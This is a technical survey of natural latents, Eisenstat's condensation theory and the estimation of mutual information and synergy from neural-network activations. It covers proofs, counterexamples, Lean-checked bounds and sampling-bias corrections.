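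With a redundancy error of 0.058 on both sides, the theorem bounds the uncertainty about the median at about 0.12 bits once we know the bias. We can halve this bound by keeping the two errors separate, since the error for the first batch is zero. The true uncertainty is about 0.041 bits.

The median is not a natural latent, however. The two batches share about 3.9 bits, because each reveals much more about the bias than whether it favors heads or tails. The median accounts for only about 0.9 of these bits. The bias itself accounts for all of them, but it can take any value between 0 and 1 and no finite batch determines it exactly, so H(Λ|X1) is infinite. Rounding the bias more coarsely makes it easier to recover from one batch but leaves more dependence between the batches. An earlier version of the theory avoids this problem by allowing latents that are partly random.

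### The connection with common information

The largest exact redund is the variable that Gács and Körner defined, and a mediator is any latent that meets Wyner's condition. Because the observed pair determines a natural latent, the information that the latent carries about the pair is its whole entropy, H(Λ). This can't exceed K, the entropy of the largest redund, and can't be less than C, the least information that any mediator carries. Since K is never greater than the mutual information and C is never less, all three must be equal:

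K(X1;X2) = I(X1;X2) = C(X1;X2) = H(Λ)

Conversely, if K equals the mutual information, the Gács–Körner variable accounts for all the dependence and is therefore a natural latent. In Wentworth and Lorell's equivalent formulation, an exact natural latent exists only if some quantity always has the same value in both variables and the variables are independent given that value.

| Observed pair | K | I | C | Exact natural latent |
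|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | A constant |
| Two photographs of the same dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | The breed |
| A bit and its copy, 1% errors | 0 | 0.919 | 0.990 | None |
| A bit and its copy, 10% errors | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 | None |

The error terms relax this demand. For the copy with 1% errors, X1 itself can serve as the latent. It is an exact mediator, and X2 leaves only 0.081 bits of uncertainty about it, so it is a good approximate natural latent even though K is 0. With 10% errors, neither X1 nor a constant is a good approximation. X2 leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about X1, while a constant has no redundancy error but leaves all 0.531 bits of dependence between X1 and X2 unexplained.

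### Any one variable, or all but one

With more than two variables, the redundancy condition has a strong and a weak form. Under strong redundancy, any single variable determines the latent. Under weak redundancy, any group that leaves out just one variable determines it. For example, a coin's bias is weakly but not strongly redundant across 1,000 flips, because a single flip reveals very little about it but any 999 give nearly the same estimate as all 1,000.

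A mediator still determines a redund under the weak form, at least when there are no errors. Once we know the mediator, the observed variables are independent, and changing any one of them can't change the redund, so the redund is constant. But Wentworth and Lorell's error bound grows with the number of variables. They recommend splitting the flips into two halves and treating each as one variable. The bias is then approximately redundant in the strong sense, and the bound involves only two redundancy errors.

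Weak redundancy can also include synergy. In the XOR triple, any two bits determine the third, so the state of the whole system is a weak redund with 2 bits of information. It is also a mediator, because no uncertainty remains once we know it. Yet the system is synergistic, with an O-information of −1. Resampling one bit at a time is misleading in the same way, because the other two bits always restore its value. Under the strong condition, the only redund is a constant, which doesn't explain the dependence between the bits, so the system has no natural latent.

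Grouping variables solves a similar problem for concepts that describe a population. Dogs usually have four legs, but one dog isn't enough to establish that, and some have three. If X1 and X2 are each a random sample of 1,000 dogs, either sample gives a good estimate of how common four legs are. However, the researcher has to know which animals to put in the samples.

Soares worried about this kind of circularity, since defining a window seems to require already knowing which things are windows. Wentworth compares the problem to cluster analysis. A standard algorithm guesses the groups, estimates the typical properties of each one, reassigns every item to the group it fits best, and repeats. The groups and their properties define each other, but usually only a few solutions are stable. Dogs also form a cluster whether we compare their faces, fur, barks or genomes, so the choice of properties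 may not matter much. This is a reasonable answer, although it relies on facts about the world rather than on the theorem.

### Do real agents agree on their predictions?

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree exactly about X1 and X2, though they may disagree about everything else. Two networks trained on different data will rarely agree exactly about anything. A 2024 LessWrong post is titled "Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures", and a simple example shows how serious the problem can be.

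Suppose X1 and X2 are strings of a million bits. Alice is almost certain that they are identical random strings, while Bob is almost certain that they are independent. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit string, and Bob's is a constant. Both latents are accurate to within a tiny fraction of a bit. Yet the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Alice's and Bob's predictions is at most 50 bits in either direction, however long the strings are. So no fixed multiple of the disagreement about predictions can bound the disagreement about latents.

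The example is less worrying if both agents keep learning. Seeing a single pair of identical strings would convert Bob to Alice's view, because a million matching bits are overwhelming evidence against independence. Agents who have seen the same kind of data are therefore unlikely to disagree in this way for long. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* partly addresses the problem for agents who are unsure which of several distributions is correct. If a latent remains approximately natural when we change the weights on those distributions, it is approximately natural under each one. Alice's string fails this test because neither string determines the other if they are independent.

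Bob must also explain all or nearly all of the dependence between the observed variables. Any dependence he leaves unexplained adds directly to the bound on the uncertainty about Alice's latent. If he misses even one bit of shared information in the photographs, he may lack the concept of breed. The theorem is therefore more informative about excellent models than about small or poorly trained ones.

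### Who chooses the variables?

Alice and Bob also have to divide the world into the same observed variables. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of two particles that are always on the same side of some point. The particles' positions share information, but a physicist might instead describe the system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and these two numbers may share none. Similarly, two Gaussian variables with equal variances and a correlation of 0.9 share 1.2 bits of information, while their sum and difference share none, even though either pair determines the other.

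Wentworth replied that physics favours some divisions over others. Causes act locally, so it makes sense to treat each small region of space and time as a variable, and it would be strange to mix the states of several distant regions into one variable. How we describe each region doesn't affect the information in it. Chan, Lang and Jenner were not convinced, because the centre of mass is an ordinary description that mixes distant particles.

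Locality gives us a reason to treat image patches and token positions as separate variables, because each has a place in the input. The neurons in a layer usually have no such position. We could replace two neurons with their sum and difference, then adjust the next layer's weights so that the network's outputs stay the same. Natural latents over the neurons could still appear or disappear.

### Dogs, atoms and synergy

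The most direct challenge to defining concepts by redundancy is that the parts of many familiar things don't seem to carry redundant information. No single atom in a dog is enough to identify it as a dog, because an atom in the same state could belong to a cat or an elephant. All the atoms together are enough, so at that level "dog" looks like synergistic information, which the strong redundancy condition excludes. Similarly, one part of a precisely built nanomachine could be in the same position whether the machine was travelling or collecting material, so it would not reveal what the machine was doing.

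Choosing larger parts helps with the dog. Any piece of tissue with intact DNA identifies the species, and so does almost any second of a video. But "dog" is then a natural latent over cells or moments, not over atoms. Larger parts also don't help with the nanomachine at a single moment if no part of it encodes the state of the whole.

Wentworth agrees that this is an unsolved problem. He thinks strong redundancy is too strict for most everyday concepts and weak redundancy is too permissive, since we can recognise a dog after losing far more than one atom. He would like an intermediate condition, under which most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms are enough to recognise the dog. He hopes the atoms would then be nearly independent given the latent. He points out that this can fail for codes built from XOR, which can hide a message so that any 2% of the parts reveal it but smaller samples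 reveal nothing. He suggests excluding such codes by limiting how much information each part can hold, because the codes he has in mind need parts that hold an enormous amount.

That limit would not be enough. Adi Shamir's 1979 secret-sharing scheme can divide a message among 1,000 parts of just ten bits each, so that any 20 parts reveal it but any 19 reveal nothing about it. Given the message, any 19 parts determine all the others, so the message is far from a mediator. A dog contains nothing like this code, and the intermediate condition may work well for ordinary objects, but a general theory still needs a principle that excludes such cases.

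The same problem can arise within a network. If two neurons jointly encode the presence of a dog as an XOR, each is useless by itself, and "dog" is not a redund over them. The network could still use the concept in everything it does, but a search for natural latents over single neurons would miss it.

### Information that nobody can read

Even when Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, computing that function may be impossible in practice. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a one-way permutation, which scrambles a message easily but which no known method can undo in a reasonable time. Mutual information does not measure this difficulty, so the original and scrambled messages are equivalent by that measure. Someone who wants to find human concepts in a network needs a translation that people can carry out. Wentworth accepted this criticism in 2023 and said that the representation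 of concepts had become his main topic.

There may also be too many natural latents. Any subset of dogs, such as the three-legged grey ones, has its own shared properties. A pattern that one artist copies from another's picture is a natural latent between the two pictures, even if nobody else has any use for it. Soares expects that a definition loose enough to include windows would admit a huge number of concepts, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals would largely determine which ones it used. If so, we could use natural latents to identify which concepts two minds could translate, but not which ones they have.

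Chan, Lang and Jenner also criticised the lack of major experiments, nearly two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. Wentworth replied that he had run some simple checks on networks that classify handwritten digits, and that he preferred to find the right definitions before gathering evidence to persuade others.

### When a group has no natural latent

If a group of variables has an exact natural latent Λ under strong redundancy, Λ is also natural for every pair in the group. Each pair's mutual information must then equal H(Λ), so all pairs must have the same mutual information, which we can check without finding Λ.

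Ordinary categories often fail this test. Two fir trees have more in common than a fir and an acacia, so a latent that held only what all trees share would leave the firs dependent on each other. A latent that also described firs in detail could explain that dependence, but nobody could recover it from an acacia. One response is to build a hierarchy, with a latent for each species and "tree" as a natural latent over those latents.

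A hierarchy doesn't work when the overlaps cross. In the earlier example of three neurons that each hold a different two of three independent bits, every pair has a natural latent, which is the bit its two neurons share. All three pairs have the same mutual information, so the group passes the test. But no bit is common to all three neurons, and the only redund for the whole group is a constant, which explains none of the dependence. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation handles such cases by allowing a separate latent for each subset of the variables.

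## Approximate concepts and overlapping concepts

Experiments cannot confirm that a latent is exactly natural, because estimates from a finite sample always contain some error. Even slight noise can also leave two variables with no exact natural latent. A theorem about natural latents is therefore useful for real networks only if its conclusion roughly holds whenever its conditions roughly hold. The theorem that lets Alice translate her concept into Bob's meets this standard, but only when each observed variable nearly determines the value of her latent. The exact bias of a coin, for example, does not satisfy this condition.

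### Random latents and determined ones

Suppose that a latent Λ consists of the breed of the dog in two photographs, together with the result of a coin flip in another room. Neither photograph determines Λ, because neither shows the coin. But anyone who has seen one photograph learns nothing more about Λ from the other, and Λ still explains all the dependence between them. Λ is a stochastic natural latent. It has the usual mediation error, I(X1;X2|Λ), but its redundancy errors count only what one variable adds to the other:

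stochastic redundancy errors: I(Λ;X2|X1) and I(Λ;X1|X2)

Wentworth and Lorell use a stricter definition for Alice and Bob, that of a deterministic natural latent. Its redundancy errors, H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2), count all the remaining uncertainty about Λ.

A simple identity links the two definitions:

H(Λ|X1) = I(Λ;X2|X1) + H(Λ|X1,X2)

The last term is the randomness left in Λ after we have seen both variables, which here is the 1 bit from the coin. Since this term is never negative, every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one. The hard question is whether a good deterministic latent exists whenever a good stochastic one does.

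The answer matters partly because the uniqueness of natural latents depends on determinism, as *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* explains. Alice's stochastic latent could include one irrelevant coin, and Bob's could include a different one. But stochastic latents are easier to look for in data. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) points out that we can search for three variables such that any two are independent given the third. If the implication holds, the variables in every such triple share a definite quantity.

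The implication holds when all the errors are zero. If we draw a graph joining the values of X1 and X2 that can occur together, the probabilities for Λ must be the same throughout each connected piece, so Λ carries information only about which piece we are in. X1 and X2 each determine the piece, and so does Λ, because a mediator determines every redund. The piece therefore explains all the dependence between X1 and X2 that Λ did, without the extra randomness.

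This argument fails when noise joins all the pieces together, and a little noise can be enough. One example from the discussion of the same post is a cold bathroom. The temperature explains why a foggy mirror and goose pimples occur together, but neither reveals the exact temperature. A deterministic latent might record only whether the room is cold enough to fog the mirror. As another reader noted, this works only if goose pimples appear at about the same temperature as the fog.

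Carol's coin is harder to simplify. Its exact bias has infinite deterministic errors but finite stochastic ones. After one batch of 1,000 flips, a second adds about half a bit of information about the bias, so the two redundancy errors total about 1 bit. Longer batches don't reduce this total, because doubling the data always adds about half a bit. One suggestion in the discussion of *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025), which offered a prize for settling the question, is to keep only the first binary digit of the bias. Like the median, that digit would usually be the same for both batches but would leave most of the dependence between them unexplained.

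### The factor of 9

In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published what they thought was a proof of the implication. It relied on resampling the latent. Suppose that X1 and X2 each provide nearly all the available information about Λ. We discard Λ and draw a replacement, Λ′, from the distribution of Λ given X2 alone. X1 then adds nothing about Λ′ for someone who knows X2, so one redundancy error is exactly zero. The theorem in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) stated that if both original errors were at most ε, the other error would be at most 9ε. The argument had three steps:

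1. Replace Λ with a variable that equals Λ with some small probability and is otherwise blank. This shrinks every error by the same factor, so it is enough to prove the theorem for tiny errors.
2. When two distributions are very close, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is approximately proportional to a squared straight-line distance, with the square roots of the probabilities as coordinates.
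3. A path of three steps, each no longer than √ε on a suitable scale, connects the two distributions that define the new error. They are therefore at most 3√ε apart, and squaring this distance gives 9ε.

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found that the approximation in step 2 of the proof is invalid here. It requires the ratio of each outcome's two probabilities to be close to 1, but step 1 shrinks both probabilities and leaves their ratio unchanged. If an outcome has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under one distribution and 1 in a million under the other, the divergence of the first from the second is about 2.2 times the approximation. Making both probabilities a thousand times smaller doesn't make the approximation more accurate.

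Harwood and Gillen also had a counterexample to the theorem itself, with a ratio above 10. Within days, Harwood, Gillen, Wentworth and Lorell had found examples in which the ratio grows without limit, so replacing 9 with a larger constant wouldn't fix the theorem. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples before publishing the theorem but had taken them for numerical error, because nearly all the probability was on one outcome. The original errors are averages over the original distribution, so combinations of values that almost never occur barely affect them, but resampling can make those combinations far more common.

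The failure also invalidated the proof of the implication, because that proof used the theorem. Wentworth and Lorell soon thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. The flaw did not affect Alice and Bob's translation theorem, because its proof involves only deterministic latents and no resampling.

### Changing the measure of error

In October 2025, Lorell proved a version of the resampling theorem with a different measure of error, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each of two distributions, U and V, with their average M:

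JS(U,V) = ½ D(U‖M) + ½ D(V‖M)

If we flip a fair coin to choose whether to draw a sample from U or V, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between U and V is the information that the sample provides about the outcome of the flip. The square root of this divergence satisfies the triangle inequality, so we can add up distances along a path without the faulty approximation.

Let e1 be the error from assuming that Λ depends only on X1, e2 the error from assuming that it depends only on X2, and em the mediation error, all in Jensen–Shannon terms. If we redraw Λ using X1 alone, the new errors satisfy

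e1′ = 0

e2′ ≤ (2√e1 + √e2)²

em′ ≤ (2√e1 + √em)²

If all three original errors are 0.001, the new ones are at most 0.009, which is again a factor of 9. A simpler but looser bound is that no new error exceeds five times the sum of the original errors.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds 1 bit, so it is a poor guide to how much a latent leaves out. If two variables are copies of one fair bit, a constant latent has a mediation error of 0.311 bits under Jensen–Shannon and 1 bit under Kullback–Leibler. If they are copies of a random string of a million bits, the errors are just under 1 bit and a million bits, respectively. Kullback–Leibler errors are also ordinary entropies and mutual informations, which makes them easier to combine in proofs. Lorell was unsure whether the theory should switch to Kullback–Leibler. The resampled latent is also still random, so the result didn't by itself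 prove the original implication.

### Three latents that are always available

Harwood and Gillen (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, approached the problem from the other side, by asking how bad the best deterministic latent can be. Three candidates exist for any pair of variables. A constant has no redundancy error and a mediation error of I(X1;X2). A copy of X1 has no mediation error, and X2 leaves H(X1|X2) bits of uncertainty about it. A copy of X2 is the mirror image. The best deterministic latent therefore has a total error of at most

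min[I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1)]

For the noisy copy of a fair bit, the better choice depends on the noise:

| Chance of a flip | Error of a constant | Error of copying X1 | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.919 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| 11% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 25% | 0.189 | 0.811 | 0.189 |

Harwood and Gillen searched numerically for the best deterministic latent in such systems, and its error followed this bound closely. Random latents can do better. With 10% flips, one such latent matches the two bits about 96% of the time when they agree and is a fair coin flip when they differ. Its redundancy errors are 0.101 bits each and its mediation error is 0.067 bits, for a total of 0.269 bits. The best deterministic total is 1.75 times as large. This ratio peaks at about 1.82 near 11% flips, and a search over pairs of three-valued variables found no reliably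 higher ratio.

However, the bound can be very loose. In the two photographs, the breed is a natural latent with no error, but the bound is 1 bit because each photograph also contains 1 bit about its own setting. The three candidates keep either all the information in a photograph or none of it, while the breed is only part of that information. A low bound still guarantees a good latent, but one can also exist when the bound is high.

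### The computer-checked theorem

In August 2026, Lorell proved the implication for the original Kullback–Leibler errors. He worked with language models for about a month and wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem covers any two variables with finitely many values. For any latent Λ, however random, there is a function Γ of the observed pair such that

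H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) + I(X1;X2|Γ) ≤ C × [I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ)]

Lorell's proof gave C = 1771. Other contributors soon lowered this to 698 and then to 96, again with proofs in Lean. The smallest constant that works is probably close to 2, judging by the numerical searches. A later example shows that it is at least 1.948.

Whether the theorem is useful in practice depends on the size of C. A constant latent already has a total error of I(X1;X2), so the theorem helps only if it guarantees a smaller error. The last column below shows how small the stochastic error must be for this when two variables share 1 bit, as the photographs do.

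| C | Deterministic error guaranteed by a total stochastic error of 0.01 bits | Stochastic error needed to improve on a constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1771 | 17.7 bits | Below 0.0006 bits |
| 96 | 0.96 bits | Below 0.0104 bits |
| 2 (conjectured) | 0.02 bits | Below 0.5 bits |

With C = 1771, an experimenter who measured an error of 0.01 bits would learn nothing about the photographs. With C = 96, the guarantee barely improves on a latent that ignores the photographs. The theorem would be useful at errors an experiment could plausibly measure only if C were near 2. The proof also doesn't show how to construct Γ.

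The theorem bounds the sum of the errors, and no similar theorem can bound the redundancy errors while holding the mediation error fixed. Take the noisy copy with 10% flips, and let Λ equal X1 one time in ten and be blank otherwise. The mediation error is 0.478 bits and the redundancy errors total 0.047. Only a random latent can mix a copy of X1 with a constant in any proportion. A constant alone has a mediation error of 0.531, slightly too high to match Λ, and any other deterministic latent has redundancy errors of at least 0.469, ten times those of Λ. If Λ equals X1 one time in a hundred, the ratio is a hundred.

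Similar computer-checked results now exist for any number of variables, with constants that depend on that number. They cover latents that we can recover from any one variable, from all but one, or from any number in between.

### Filing information under the right variables

These theorems still assign one latent to a whole group of variables. Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) gives each subset of the variables its own latent, so it can handle the three neurons that each hold a different pair of the independent bits A, B and C.

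Abram Demski explains the idea with an information desk in *Condensation* (2025). Clerks keep reference notebooks, each tagged with one or more questions. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The system is judged only by how much text the clerk has to fetch, and less is better. If two notebooks repeat the same material, the clerk fetches it twice when a visitor asks about both. If everything is in one huge notebook, the clerk fetches irrelevant text when a visitor asks about a single topic. The best system puts shared material in a notebook tagged with exactly the questions it helps answer.

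In the mathematical version, the questions are the observed variables and the notebooks are latents. Λ_S is the latent that contributes to the variables in the subset S. Together, the latents that contribute to a variable must determine it. The conditioned score of a query Q, which may include any number of variables, is

score(Q) = Σ H(Λ_S | all latents for larger sets that contain S), over every S that overlaps Q

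The entropies are conditional because a clerk who fetches Λ_S also fetches every latent above it, and can use those to interpret Λ_S. The score is always at least H(Q), the entropy of the variables in the query. A condensation is perfect if the score equals H(Q) for every query.

The three neurons have a perfect condensation, although the group has no natural latent:

| Where the bits are filed | One neuron | Two neurons | All three |
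|---|---|---|---|
| Every neuron's two bits under that neuron alone | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A, B and C under the whole group | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Each bit under the two neurons that hold it | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Minimum possible | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Assigning a concept to the wrong variables also wastes bits. *Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) describes three words that share a topic, either animals or tools. Each word has 1 bit for the topic and 1 bit of its own. If we assign the topic to words 2 and 3 only, the latent for word 1 must repeat it, and a query about words 1 and 2 takes 4 bits instead of 3. In this theory, a concept is therefore a piece of information together with the set of variables it concerns.

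### When a perfect condensation exists

Eisenstat proved that a condensation is perfect exactly when every variable determines all the latents that contribute to it and the latents depend on one another only through the latents for larger sets. With two variables, this is equivalent to having an exact natural latent, so the noisy copy has no perfect condensation.

In the XOR triple, any two bits determine the third, but no two share any information. If we store each bit only under its own variable, a query about all three retrieves 3 bits when 2 would be enough. We can instead store X1 under variables 1 and 3, and X2 under variables 2 and 3. Then no query retrieves excess bits except the one about X3 alone, which retrieves 2 bits instead of 1. Demski traces such failures to negative interaction information, which indicates synergy.

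Gillen and Chiang (2026) work through an example closer to real data in *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents*. Thirty-six points on a plane form four clusters, arranged in two pairs. The clusters in each pair have nearby centres, and all four clusters have the same shape, which is either round or stretched along one of two diagonals.

A model could generate these points one at a time, each depending on all the earlier ones. This is perfectly efficient for a query about all 36 points, but a query about the last point also requires all the earlier ones. A model that generates the whole picture from one list of random numbers has the same problem with any small query. A much better system stores the shape under all 36 points, the centre of each group under the points in that group, the centre of each cluster under its own points, and the remaining noise under single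 points. Its scores are close to the minimum for most queries, but not perfect, because one point gives only a rough idea of its cluster's centre.

### What two condensations must agree on

Two agents with perfect condensations of the same variables may still have different individual latents. For example, one agent might record where a cluster is on the plane, while the other records its offset from the centre of its group. Neither record determines the other on its own, but each does once we add the group's centre, which is filed above both. Eisenstat's theorem generalises this. For any subset S, one agent's latent for S and all the latents above it together determine the other agent's corresponding collection, and vice versa.

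For imperfect condensations, the theorem bounds how uncertain we remain about one agent's latent after seeing a chosen collection of the other agent's latents. Some information may have leaked into neighbouring latents, so it usually helps to choose a slightly larger collection. The bound also grows with any dependence between latents that the latents above them don't explain.

Sometimes no dictionary can match two systems' concepts one to one. Eisenstat considers a random walk, a path that moves up or down by chance at each step. One agent could summarise it by recording the position halfway along, then at the midpoint of each half, and so on. Another could divide the path at different points. Both systems are reasonable, but no single record in one matches a record in the other. Eisenstat expects a few records from one system to nearly determine each record in the other, which is a weaker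 relationship than a one-to-one match.

### From condensation to natural latents and back

A natural latent over two variables becomes a condensation if we file Λ under the pair and whatever remains of each variable under that variable. The excess scores are then the familiar errors:

score(X1) − H(X1) = H(Λ|X1)

score(X1,X2) − H(X1,X2) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ|X1,X2)

If every error of the natural latent is at most ε, every score is within 2ε of its minimum. Gillen and Chiang prove a similar result for larger groups under strong redundancy. Harwood and Gillen's bound compares two errors. For the noisy copy, these are the excess score from assigning a copy of X1 to the pair and the excess score from assigning nothing to it.

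In the other direction, Gillen and Chiang show that a good condensation contains many natural latents. For any subset of the variables, the latents that contribute to more than one member together form an approximate natural latent in the weak sense, which we can recover from all the members but one. For the three neurons, this latent consists of the bits A, B and C, and we can recover all three from any two neurons.

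A strong natural latent is one that any single member of the subset nearly determines. It also requires that nearly all the information the members share be in latents that contribute to every member, with no extra structure among smaller sets. This condition holds for each pair of neurons but not for all three together. It holds approximately for the points in one cluster but not for all 36 points, because clusters and groups have structure of their own.

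Determining each latent from a single variable is a demanding requirement for concepts such as the bias of a coin. Eisenstat has since proposed a looser condition, almost perfect condensation, under which any large enough share of the variables that a latent contributes to must nearly determine it. This resembles Wentworth's hope of recognising a dog from a small random sample of its atoms. Eisenstat's example uses several biased dice, and each observation is the sum of the rolls of two of them. One observation reveals little about either die, but many together reveal the biases, even though the sets of observations for different dice overlap. If these sets also differ enough from one another, each latent in one such condensation should match a latent in any other. Eisenstat acknowledges that the example is artificial and that the theory needs more realistic ones.

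Demski raises a more basic doubt about the assumption that visitors ask questions in groups. If they asked only one question at a time and storage were unlimited, the best system would be a separate compressed notebook for each answer, with no shared concepts. He suggests that a better model would weigh storage space against the effort of retrieval. The theory also leaves out the computation needed to get an answer from the notebooks, so it doesn't solve the problem of translations that exist but nobody can carry out.

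Condensation also provides a way to score a set of latents but not a way to find one. Even scoring is infeasible for large systems if we check every query, since 100 neurons have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ non-empty subsets. Each score also requires estimating the entropies of latents and of groups of variables from a finite number of activations.

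## Estimating these quantities from activations

The examples so far started from known probabilities, but for a trained network we have only its activations on a finite set of inputs. This causes two problems before we decompose any information. The information in real-valued activations can be infinite, and when it is finite, a limited sample tends to make neurons look more synergistic than they are.

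### Precision is part of the definition

Suppose a neuron's activation depends only on the picture and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If we sort the activations into 8 equal bins, the neuron has 3 bits of information about the picture. With 1,024 bins it has 10 bits, and the amount keeps growing as the bins get narrower. Adding noise sets a similar limit. If a Gaussian activation has a standard deviation of 1, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 leaves 3.3 bits, and reducing the noise to 0.01 leaves 6.6 bits. Two studies that choose different bins or noise levels therefore measure different quantities.

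Although information about a label can't be infinite, it can still be meaningless. Ehrlich and colleagues point out that a network with continuous activations almost always gives different inputs different activations, so each layer determines the input and therefore the label. With ten equally likely classes, every layer has the full 3.32 bits of information about the label, whatever the network has learned. A single neuron also determines the label if it gives every input in the dataset a different value. All the redundancy measures compared earlier would then give 3.32 bits for any two such neurons, even if their weights were random.

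This problem caused a well-known dispute. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby binned the activations of small networks and tracked how much information each layer contained about the input and the label. They reported that layers first gained information about the label and then lost information about the input, and suggested that this compression helped networks generalise. Andrew Saxe and colleagues found networks that generalised without compressing. They traced the reported compression to activation functions that flatten at both ends, which push many activations into the same few bins. Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues then showed that the binned values measure how tightly activations cluster. Clustering may still matter because it makes the next layer's task easier, but it is not a loss of mutual information.

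Ehrlich and colleagues avoid the problem by training networks whose neurons can output only a few values. The next layer then receives exactly the values that the researcher records, so the information is finite and the data processing inequality holds. Binning an ordinary network's activations after training doesn't guarantee this, because later layers can use distinctions that the bins hide. Goldfeld and colleagues add Gaussian noise to every activation, which also gives a well-defined answer, provided the noise is present when the network runs. Both methods change the network, so the results may not apply to networks with ordinary activations.

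### What a finite sample can guarantee

Two kinds of estimator are common for continuous variables. Nearest-neighbour estimators rely on distances between samples. For each sample, the method of Alexander Kraskov and colleagues (2004) finds the distance to the k-th closest sample when X and Y are considered together. It then counts how many samples are within that distance in X alone, nX, and in Y alone, nY. If X nearly determines Y, samples that are close in one are close in both, so the counts are low. The estimate is

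I(X;Y) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(nX + 1) + ψ(nY + 1)]

Here N is the number of samples, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The result is in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. Neither count can be below k − 1, so the estimate can't exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k). With 10,000 samples and k = 3, the maximum is 8.3 nats, or 12 bits, even if the variables share more information than that.

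Variational estimators train a network f to give high scores to real pairs of X and Y and low scores to mismatched pairs. They use the fact that, for any f,

I(X;Y) ≥ average of f over real pairs − ln(average of e^f over mismatched pairs)

A better f gives a higher lower bound, but a few rare pairs with very high scores can dominate the average of the exponential. An event with a probability of 1 in N has at least a one-in-four chance of not appearing in N samples. If the sample misses these rare pairs, the estimate can be far above the true bound.

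McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no method can escape this limit without making assumptions about the data. If a method's lower bound is correct at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution, then with N ≥ 50 samples the bound will be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats at least 96% of the time. That is 27 bits for 1,000 samples and 47 bits for a million. Guaranteeing 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the proof that MINE, a popular variational estimator, needs far fewer samples.

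The reason resembles the birthday problem. Suppose 1,000 samples are all different. They might come from a distribution with unlimited entropy, but they might also come from one with 50 million equally likely outcomes, which would produce a repeat only about 1% of the time. A guarantee that covers every distribution must allow for the second case, whose entropy is 25.6 bits. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so the same limit applies to any guaranteed lower bound on it.

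This limit hardly matters for a label with ten classes, which carries at most 3.32 bits. It matters much more when we measure how much information two layers or two models share without specifying a target, because that amount can be hundreds of bits. McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up the guarantee and instead training one model to predict X without Y and another to predict X from Y, then taking the difference between their average cross-entropy errors. In their tests, this worked better than variational lower bounds, but the estimate can be too high or too low.

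### Sampling bias that looks like synergy

When activations have only a few levels, we can simply count how often each combination occurs and put the observed frequencies into the formulas. This is called the plug-in estimate. Chance patterns in the sample make it too high on average. If neurons and labels are independent, the spurious information is approximately

bias ≈ (r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

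where r is the number of activation patterns and c is the number of classes. With ten classes, the formula gives:

| What the observer reads | Patterns | Bias with 1,000 samples | Bias with 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron with 4 levels | 4 | 0.019 | 0.002 |
| Two neurons with 4 levels | 16 | 0.097 | 0.010 |
| One neuron with 8 levels | 8 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Two neurons with 8 levels | 64 | 0.409 | 0.041 |

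With 1,000 samples, the pair of four-level neurons appears to carry 0.097 bits about the label, while the two neurons measured separately appear to carry 0.039 bits in total. By the PID equations, the difference of 0.058 bits is synergy minus redundancy. An experimenter would therefore find at least 0.058 bits of synergy between two neurons that are independent of the label. Using eight levels instead of four would raise this minimum to about 0.32 bits.

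*Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* (Lorenz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this pattern in simulated neurons. The bias was much larger for synergy than for redundancy, especially with discrete variables, and the gap grew with the number of parameters needed to describe the probabilities. Results were similar with BROJA, I_min and minimum mutual information, so switching between these measures doesn't solve the bias problem. One layer could therefore appear to have more synergy than another only because the researcher used more levels or fewer samples for it.

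Treating the collection of pictures as the whole population, as Gutknecht and colleagues did, removes the bias by definition. But a few neurons may then be enough to identify every picture, even if they respond at random. Any other neuron would then have no unique information relative to them, even if it was the only one that detected dogs.

### Shuffling and other corrections

The simplest check is to shuffle the labels among the pictures and repeat the calculation. Shuffling removes any real connection between them, so the information that remains is spurious, and we can subtract its average over many shuffles from the original estimate. This works well for neurons that carry little information about the label but can overcorrect for informative ones. Lorenz and colleagues found that the bias falls as information rises, because an informative neuron has fewer possible responses to each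 class. For example, the estimate for a four-level neuron whose level depends only on the class has almost no bias, but this correction would still subtract about 0.02 bits.

Panzeri and Treves (1996) instead calculate the expected bias and subtract it. The difficulty is deciding how many patterns are possible, since a small sample may not contain the rare ones.

A different kind of shuffling reduces the extra bias of pairs. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) describes an estimator that adds the entropy found by shuffling each neuron's responses separately within a class, and subtracts the entropy found by multiplying the neurons' individual probabilities. Both entropies describe the responses to each class without the correlations between neurons, so with unlimited data they are equal and cancel. With limited data, the shuffled entropy has nearly the same bias as the entropy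 of the real joint responses, so most of the bias cancels.

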